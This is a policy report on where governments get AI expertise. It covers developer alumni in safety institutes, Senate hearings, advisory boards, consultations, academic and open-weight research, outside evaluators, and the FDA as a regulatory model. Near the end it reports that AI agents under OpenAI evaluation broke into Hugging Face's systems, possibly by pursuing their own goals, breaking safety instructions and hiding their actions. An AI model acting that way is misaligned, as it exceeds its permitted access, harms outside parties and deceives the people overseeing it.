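Only some of the work requires skills found almost entirely at developers, although defenders of hiring from them argue that nobody else has the skill. Few people outside the companies have trained a very large model or managed the systems that monitor AI agents inside a developer. But intelligence agencies have people who understand hacking, and government laboratories employ biologists who understand dangerous pathogens. AISI draws on GCHQ and universities, and CAISI works with other federal agencies. For these subjects, a government can combine its existing specialists with engineers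 who know how to get the best performance out of a model, and not all of those engineers have to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The other half of the reply, that former insiders know where to look, is more convincing. Someone who has worked at a developer knows which records exist, which tests the company runs privately, and which parts of a published safety report are likely to be thin. AISI's record is consistent with this. Under scientific leaders who had all worked for developers, it broke the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported unfavourably on GPT-6 Astra, a model made by Irving's former employer, which is some evidence that former insiders do not simply stay loyal to the companies they left. This record does not show that former insiders were necessary, because no similar institute has tried to do the same work without them.

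OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. This may suggest that OpenAI does not see competent testers as a serious threat, but it may also prefer a friendly federal centre to stricter rules elsewhere. We therefore cannot judge from its support whether CAISSI would be independent.

A government could run a better test by giving a team of former developer staff and a team of academics and intelligence officers the same access to the same model. Each team would list the risks it would examine before seeing the other's list. If the lists were nearly the same, officials could worry less about where testers used to work. If the former insiders found more faults but overlooked whole subjects, it would make sense to hire both kinds of people and let someone from outside the industry choose the questions. This would cost very little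 compared with a training run, and AISI already has enough staff from different backgrounds to try it.

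## Who is heard as an expert: hearings, boards and consultations

Legislators and ministers also learn about AI from the people they invite to hearings and appoint to boards. An invitation can give someone with a reputation for technical knowledge a say over policy.

### Twenty-one witnesses before the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six, a total of 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by recurring idea.

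Leach concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". This conclusion depends on how one counts them, because Leach gives several witnesses more than one label.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses labelled only as technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio (academia and industry) | 10 | 48% |
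| Adding Margaret Mitchell (ethics research and industry) | 11 | 52% |
| Adding Helen Toner and William Saunders (formerly industry) | 13 | 62% |

Leach's text gives the industry share as ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the list of 21 witnesses.

The five borderline witnesses do not represent the industry well. Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, had co-founded an AI company, but he had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Toner had left OpenAI's board after voting to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Saunders had resigned from the company. Without these five, industry was the largest group but well short of a majority. But the subcommittee called its sixth hearing "Insiders' Perspectives", so even critics gained standing from having worked in or around the companies.

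Industry was more prominent at hearings on AI regulation in general. The nine witnesses at the first three hearings were five company executives and four professors. Witnesses at the later hearings on journalism and election deepfakes included publishers, broadcasters, a state official and three small technology firms.

Leach finds that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values. Remarks about AI's benefits at two of the hearings fit this account. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed both among AI's productive uses without the qualification.

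Other examples are weaker evidence of industry influence. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the contest with Chinese values at the first hearing, so senators apparently brought some of these ideas with them. Leach looked for industry's framing and does not report how often each idea came up or who raised it first, so the study is better evidence that senators and executives agreed than that the executives persuaded the senators.

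Academics made large claims too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the second hearing that AI matching human abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. That estimate is a matter of economics rather than computer science.

### Whom governments invite

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine private "AI Insight Forums", saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough. Before the first one, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to hold secret meeting with AI leaders* (2023) listed Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the expected guests. It also listed a union president, a civil rights leader and the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that artists who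 used AI complained of being left out, and that groups objected to the meetings being private. Schumer replied that the guest list was balanced.

The series of forums as a whole was more balanced than the first one. Around 60 per cent of the first forum's 22 guests were prominent figures from technology companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). After six forums, 44 of 108 attendees had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. "Industry" here extends well beyond AI developers, to companies such as Mastercard and the dating company Match Group. In Miller's lists for the second to ninth forums, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft fill only 8 of 143 places.

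Senators' attendance varied between the forums, however. More than two-thirds of the Senate attended the first. Apart from the four hosts, Miller names two senators who came to the eighth, on catastrophic risks, and five who came to the ninth, on national security. Most senators therefore attended the session with the most technology executives and missed those where other people had more of the time. Schumer said "we learned so much" after the first forum, according to a transcript, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. But the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* says that prepared remarks from chief executives do little to help lawmakers get into the issues.

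The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, announced in April 2024, leaned further towards business. Ten of its 22 members ran technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Three more ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the arms maker Northrop Grumman. Of the other nine, five came from civil society and think tanks, three were public officials and one was an academic, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. The board was meant to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, which explains why it included the heads of an airline and an oil company. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees.

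The European Commission had appointed a comparable body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, in 2018. Nearly half of its 52 members came from companies and business associations, among them Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, and most of the others came from universities. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in 2019 that the group had dropped a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and blamed pressure from industry members. Business therefore already had a large place on such bodies four years before ChatGPT, and before today's frontier developers became famous.

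In 2026 officials turned to both company staff and their own experts. The Federal Reserve's AI task force includes Chad Jones of Anthropic, and the British prime minister relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI) when he answered MPs.

### Drafting the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, wrote three drafts and took comments on each, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

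Developers could take part in the general meetings, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission gave them these because they were the ones who would have to follow the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that this was privileged access. Both points are reasonable, since the people who run a safety test know whether a proposed rule for it is workable but also have an interest in calling an expensive rule unworkable.

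Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, say that each draft of the code was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. The third draft did move risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers of the most capable models must assess to a list of further risks to consider. The chairs may have given way to pressure, or accepted that nobody yet knew how to measure such risks in a general-purpose model. Meta refused to sign the final code, so at least one large developer did not get the text it wanted.

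### What commenters put in writing

Anyone can answer a public consultation, whereas people take part in hearings and boards by invitation. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite written comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also use this system to ask for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence on AI that people submitted this way. They found 40 federal proposals and requests closely related to AI that had led to some government response. From 13,698 comments, they removed those shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and a few other kinds, which left 2,664.

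A language model then extracted the citations. On a hand-labelled sample, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Multiplying by the study's ratios gives the figures for other commenters at the same length:

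- 4.0 × 1.67 = 6.7 for a trade association or coalition
- 4.0 × 2.15 = 8.6 for a government body
- 4.0 × 2.32 = 9.3 for a civil society group
- 4.0 × 2.40 = 9.6 for a university

Individuals averaged about 2.5 citations and were the only group that cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as single firms, which suggests that companies leave much of the legal argument to their associations.

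Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves unusually often because an earlier study had found that the food industry did so in public health consultations. About half of the business comments included a self-citation, but this share was not reliably different from other groups'. Across business, civil society, universities and trade associations, 38 organisations produced 55 per cent of all self-citations. In their discussion, Tran and colleagues nevertheless write that business commenters most often refer to their own research. This is hard to reconcile with the study's figures, which show that 15.6 per cent of the research articles businesses cited were their own, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities.

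The results count against the theory that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. They are compatible with two other theories. A company that officials already regard as the expert may not need to cite sources, or its most useful evidence may be its own unpublished experience. The study cannot distinguish between these two theories, and it did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. It also covers businesses of every kind, so its results may not apply to the few that train frontier models.

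Businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 comments, or 27 per cent. *Lost in Translation* (2025) counts 106 firms, or 23.7 per cent of respondents, and 161 individuals in an Australian consultation on AI. The table compares these figures with those for bodies whose members were chosen by officials.

| Setting | Total | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearings, 2023–24 | 21 witnesses | 43% |
| First Insight Forum | 22 guests | About 60% |
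| First six Insight Forums | 108 guests | 41% |
| Homeland Security board | 22 members | 59% |
| US comments on AI | 2,664 comments | 27% |
| Australian consultation | About 447 responses | 24% |

The figure for the hearings includes the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast and the eight technology executives, and definitions vary somewhat between sources. Even so, companies make up a larger share where officials choose the speakers than where anyone can write in. This is partly because open consultations attract members of the public. When individuals are excluded, firms' share in Australia rises to 37 per cent, not far below their share of the Senate witnesses.

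Companies do not appear to dominate public comments on AI more than they did comments in older fields. In a study of nearly 1,700 comments on US rules from 1994 to 2001, mostly about transport and the workplace, the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business interests had written about 57 per cent. Their figure includes trade associations, which Tran and colleagues count separately, so the true difference between AI and these fields is smaller than it looks.

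### Knowledge or lobbying

Companies may be heard at hearings, on boards and in consultations because officials believe they know more, which would be expert authority, or because they have worked harder and spent more to get in. Interviews from early 2024 suggest that both were happening as US AI policy took shape. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, excluding anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered.

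Interviewees raised agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in 9, and the status of the companies and their staff in 7. These counts show how many people noticed each channel of influence, but are weak evidence of how strong it was. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy.

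Status is the channel closest to expert authority. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that executives dismissed outside experts as old and out of touch, and presented "the builders" as the people who really understood AI. Another said that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", which has little to do with knowledge. Newspapers may strengthen the effect. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times which found that company representatives supplied 67 per cent of the quotations and civil society 6 per cent, and that company representatives appeared as experts and civil society as sceptics.

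Ordinary lobbying is easier to count. In 2023, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington and accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. Personal ties mattered too. Microsoft, which a former top aide to Schumer had joined, was the only company with two representatives at the first Insight Forum. Lobbyists can also exploit a gap in knowledge. A current or former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details because they have more statistics and can produce new ones.

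Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the view that agencies turn to an industry's experts partly because they lack expertise of their own. Yet governments mostly asked for chief executives rather than the people who know the most about the models. Some, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, are researchers by training, but Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith, who is a lawyer. An engineer who had trained a model would know more about it than most of the people at the first forum. Governments may invite chief executives largely because a chief executive can promise what the company will do, so the guest lists are weaker evidence of deference to knowledge than they first appear.

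A better test would separate knowledge from financial interest, and the eighth Insight Forum came close to this. Its 17 guests included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, investors and several academics. Schumer asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial stake. Russell has taken a side in this debate and nobody published the answers, but if his account is right, the senators had a reason to discount what some of the experts told them.

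Officials' decisions could provide stronger evidence. If officials defer to knowledge, they would follow companies on what a model can do, but much less on who should pay when it causes harm. They would also give former employees and well-informed academics about as much weight as current executives. If lobbying influences them more, companies would get their way most often where the most money is at stake for them, whether or not they know more about the question. Altman told the first Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models, but Congress did not act, which is hard to read as deference to OpenAI's expertise. Lobbying may explain the inaction, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but most bills fail in Congress, whatever their subject.

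Researchers would need to see what officials changed and why, because officials can mention a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 US rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The EU code is more promising, because three drafts and a final version are public. If the Commission published every comment that developers and academics made on each draft, outsiders could trace which changes followed whose advice. They could then check whether the developers' successful objections concerned a test's effectiveness or its cost.

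## Rival experts: academics, open-weight researchers and ethics scholars

A government that doubts a developer's claims can consult outside experts. Academics assess the published evidence on AI, some researchers study the inner workings of models that anyone can download, and scholars of AI ethics study how the technology affects people. A few small non-profits also test the newest models when developers give them access.

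### Academics and the evidence that reaches them

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned it and AISI provides its secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers come mostly from universities and research institutes, and claim to be good at weighing evidence about AI, whether or not they have built AI systems. They had full control of the text, though 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reviewed a draft.

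The report relies on published work, which on some subjects comes from the developers themselves. It marks references from AI companies with an asterisk. In its table of ways to reduce risk, 14 of the 23 citations have one, compared with none of the 19 in its passage on what developers do not disclose.

That passage says outsiders often lack details of training data, safety problems that arose during development and internal test results. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as security. But they note that filtering the training data can stop a model from learning about biological threats, so an auditor who can't see the data lacks important information.

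The report synthesises existing research, so it was unlikely to reveal much that developers had hidden, but it gives ministers a summary that no developer controls. The second edition is narrower than the first because it leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to other bodies. Developers have less of an advantage over outsiders on those subjects. The United States declined to back the second edition.

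One of those other bodies is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The American representative objected that governing AI was not the UN's business, so the complaint was about the UN's authority rather than the experts' knowledge.

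The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its preliminary report that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It found no standard independent assessment like those for medicines and aircraft, so assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill. It also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

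Critics question the panel's independence. Four of its members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund), but Tech Policy Press objects that it doesn't give the amounts. These are reasons for better disclosure, but weak evidence that the panel favours developers, given what it wrote about their goodwill.

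Governments have listened to the panel while continuing to consult the companies. Brookings notes that within about six weeks in 2026, the G7 brought frontier AI executives into its leaders' talks in Évian, France, and all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for a dialogue that drew on the panel's report.

### Who writes the papers

Universities still write most of the published research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI section of arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. A language model sorted the papers by their authors' employers, and in a test on 100 papers it was right 93 per cent of the time. About a third of the papers had no usable affiliation. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand for each year and divided the rest in the same proportions, which gives these estimates:

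| Authors' employers | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 8,056 (64%) | 28,541 (64%) |
| Industry only | 1,131 (9%) | 3,911 (9%) |
| Both | 3,332 (27%) | 12,380 (28%) |

The number of papers more than tripled, but the shares hardly moved. "Academic" here includes national laboratories.

The study also compares the number of joint papers with the number expected by chance. If authors teamed up at random, a paper with *k* authors would include both academics and company staff with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* − *p*^*k*, where *p* is industry's share of authors. The study's figures imply that *p* is about 0.28, so around 81 per cent of five-author papers would be joint. In most months, only 15 to 25 per cent of all papers were joint. The ratio of actual to expected joint papers stayed between about 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after Maganur and Kejriwal filled in the missing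 affiliations.

Random pairing is an unrealistic standard because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution. Two universities would probably score low as well. The ratio shows no lasting trend, so the data fit a divide between universities and companies that was already wide in 2021 and has stayed that way, rather than the deepening one that Maganur and Kejriwal describe. An official who reads the literature therefore reads mainly academics' work, although companies build nearly all the notable models. A count of papers can't show how many of them deal with frontier models.

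### What a downloaded model lets outsiders check

Researchers who work on open-weight models claim to know what is inside a model because they have examined it. One example is a 2025 study by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Authors were suing AI companies for training on their books, and the courts wanted to know whether a model contains copies of those books.

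Cooper's team gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved along the book and repeated the test. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly unless nearly every token has a probability close to 100 per cent. At 90 per cent per token, the model would reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts. To reproduce it more than half the time, the model needs an average of about 98.6 per cent per token.

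Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book by this stricter test, but far less of most other books. Meta's own report on Llama 3 had given average rates of memorisation across samples of training data, from which an author could not have learned whether the model had memorised a particular book.

This measurement would not have been possible with closed access, because the interfaces to closed models generally don't reveal the probability the model assigns to a text that the customer supplies. A researcher would have to request each passage hundreds of times and count the exact matches, which the developer's filters might block. Even with the weights, a researcher can't tell how the model learned the book's text, since some passages may have come from quotations on websites. Open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, so a finding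 about one may not hold for the other.

Governments have mostly protected this kind of research, though often for other reasons. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and the EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some of its documentation duties. But a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and the UN panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none".

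### Gender Shades

Ethics scholars claim expertise in how AI systems treat different groups of people, and they can sometimes demonstrate it without access to a model's weights. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested how commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified people's gender from photographs.

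They suspected existing test sets hid errors because most of the faces were light-skinned. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist helped classify skin type on a standard six-point scale. They sent every photograph to each company's paid interface and compared the errors by skin type and gender. In 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test on updated versions of the software.

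| Company | Error, all faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The problem was hard to see in the overall figures. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the photographs, so IBM's 34.7 per cent error rate for them added only 7.4 percentage points to its overall rate. A customer who saw only the overall rate would have expected the software to work for about seven in eight people, regardless of their sex or skin colour.

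IBM and Microsoft responded by announcing improved versions. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs it had assembled itself, while Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17 per cent. Differences between the tests may explain much of this gap, but a buyer who had seen only IBM's figure would not have known the gap existed. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon's software, which the first test had not covered, and found an error rate of 31 per cent for darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a particular person, which is what police forces use such software for.

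Outside scholars had raised a problem with face recognition, and the companies disputed its extent. The US government could check for itself because its measurement laboratory, NIST, had the software and the photographs. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 face-recognition programs from 99 developers. Many of them wrongly matched two different people far more often when the faces were African American or Asian than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. The most accurate programs showed much smaller differences.

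### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading a Google team that studied AI ethics. Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that developers racing to build larger language models were neglecting problems such as energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and the risk that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding.

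Bender and Gebru's paper reviewed other people's research and reported no new experiment. Google's researchers had cleaned one of the company's widely used datasets by removing every web page that contained any of about 400 words, many of them sexual, and had published this rule. One of the paper's better points was that the rule would also remove pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. An audit by Jesse Dodge and colleagues later in 2021 found that the filter disproportionately removed text about sexual orientation.

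The paper was less reliable on energy. It repeated an outside estimate that an automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers later calculated that the real figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Google knew much more about this than its critics, who had to rely on estimates because the company had not published the figure.

The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) refers to the claim that a language model strings words together without any reference to meaning. People can still argue about whether models understand anything, but an official who took the phrase as a forecast of their abilities would have been badly misled. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

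In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted the resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google made the decision and that it was a dismissal. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work, including work on making models more efficient. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential files.

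Nine members of Congress wrote to Google to ask what had happened, but Congress took no further action. Dean's criticism had some merit, as the energy figure shows. But conference reviewers normally deal with such faults, and the paper's reviewers had accepted it. An official who consults a company's ethics researcher can't know which findings the employer has held back.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

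METR and Epoch AI claim a different skill, measuring what models can do. Some of their best work needs no special access. In early 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. But it shows that people's impressions of a tool, which developers often quote, can be wrong even about whether it helps or hinders them.

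Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath, shows how hard it is to stay independent. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch AI disclosed only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25 per cent. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch AI tested o3 when it went on sale the following April and publicly reported a score of about 10 per cent, much lower than the announcement had implied. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power for its own result.

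Evaluators also hire from a small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Epoch AI, left with two colleagues in 2025 to start a company that sells training material to AI developers.

The same few people also contribute to the official assessments. Staff of Epoch AI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the panel's other members are among the report's senior advisers. The report and the panel's document both cite Stanford's count of notable models, which rests on the list that Epoch AI picks by hand. The figure therefore depends on one institute's judgement, although a minister who sees it in both documents may take the repetition as confirmation.

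### Knowing how a model is built and knowing what it does

Many developers think the relevant expert is someone who knows how models work and where they are heading, while these groups think it is someone who knows how models affect people, institutions and the law.

The best-known argument for studying AI's effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, and as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a steam engine. Similarly, a hospital or a court must change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable before a capable model makes much difference. Engineers who build models have no special knowledge of how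 institutions make these changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone. A shop and a fraudster can both use a model to write a persuasive email, and the model lacks the context to distinguish them, so the best defences are often elsewhere, for example in the software that screens incoming mail. A product's accuracy may also depend on where people use it. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan, who had not built the tool, tested it on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

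On this view, governments ask developers about jobs, schools and elections largely because they mistake skill at building AI for expertise in those subjects.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered part of this argument a few months earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepts that slow experiments, laws and human habits hold back even very intelligent systems, but argues that the systems will increasingly find ways around these obstacles. He thinks AI could then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. An AI system, unlike an electric motor, may be able to do much of the work of redesigning the factory. If so, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide, and people with early knowledge of the next model are better placed to advise a government.

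The case for relying on developers' expertise is even stronger for harms. A criminal can use a new model to attack a bank without the procurement delays that slow a hospital's adoption. Research on effects also lags behind the newest models, so if a new model is dangerous enough, a government that waits to measure its effects will act too late.

Each side would benefit if its view prevailed. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that outside experts and former government evaluators think the two companies are trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Scholars of AI's effects would gain influence and funding if governments agreed with them.

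For many decisions, a government can use both kinds of knowledge. It can ask engineers whether a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, and ask people who run banks how quickly they could fix it. The disagreement matters most when a model could cause harm before any institution has adopted it. This happened in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems.

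The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations for the break-in, which may both be true. The default one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions can control AI. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Security specialists outside OpenAI could investigate the first from records of the break-in. Testing the second properly would require comparing earlier versions of the agents and examining how OpenAI rewarded them in training, and OpenAI holds that evidence.

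## Drug approval: regulators who reanalyse the evidence

A drug company, like an AI developer, produces most of the evidence about its own product. It pays for the trials and analyses the results first. But it can't sell the drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that the drug is safe and works. The FDA has a say in what the trials measure, receives the records of individual patients, and has its own statisticians redo the analysis.

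### How the FDA got its veto

The first general federal drug law, passed in 1906, let the government act against a medicine only once it was on sale. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that begins with this disaster, reports that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug. The agency could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

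A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They did not have to show that it worked. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Merrell regarded approval as a formality, and one of its executives pressed Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits. Kelsey objected that the application relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. Each time she found it incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it, which restarted the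 60-day review period. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Kelsey had no evidence at the time that thalidomide harmed unborn children, and no laboratory results of her own. But she had the training to see what was missing from Merrell's evidence, and the law let her insist on it. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 German babies with severe birth defects and 17 cases in the United States. Some of the American cases occurred because Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, a practice the law barely regulated.

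President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, and a photograph in University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* shows him handing Kelsey a pen. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to tell the FDA before testing it on people. Drugs were also no longer approved by default when the FDA did not respond.

The FDA had too few scientists to apply the new standard to the drugs it had let through since 1938, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences to recruit panels of experts. Much of the agency's early expertise therefore came from people who worked for neither the FDA nor the drug companies. After the panels' review, the FDA judged about 1,000 of more than 3,400 products ineffective.

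### Reputation as a source of power

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's legal powers depend on its reputation. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists four parts of this reputation: whether the agency makes the right decisions, has the expertise to make them, follows proper procedure, and is compassionate and free from improper influence. A company that thinks the FDA's scientists are competent has less reason to fight them in court, and a politician who overrules a trusted agency takes a risk.

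Carpenter divides the resulting power into three kinds. Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something, gatekeeping power is the ability to keep a drug off the market, and conceptual power is the ability to shape how people think about medicines. *How The FDA Remade Drug Development* (learninghealthadam), written by a former FDA employee, identifies conceptual power as Carpenter's central insight. The FDA helped establish the now familiar three-phase sequence of trials, for example, and companies plan their research around it.

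A regulator has conceptual power when the industry learns to think like it, which is roughly the reverse of cultural capture. In AI, ideas have mostly travelled from developers to governments, because developers published their own policies for testing dangerous capabilities before most governments had any.

Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that capture can't explain most of the FDA's history, since the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its new powers. That opposition is good evidence about how the agency acquired those powers, but weaker evidence about how it has used them since 1992, when companies began to pay part of its costs.

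### One application, step by step

A new drug usually goes through the following stages.

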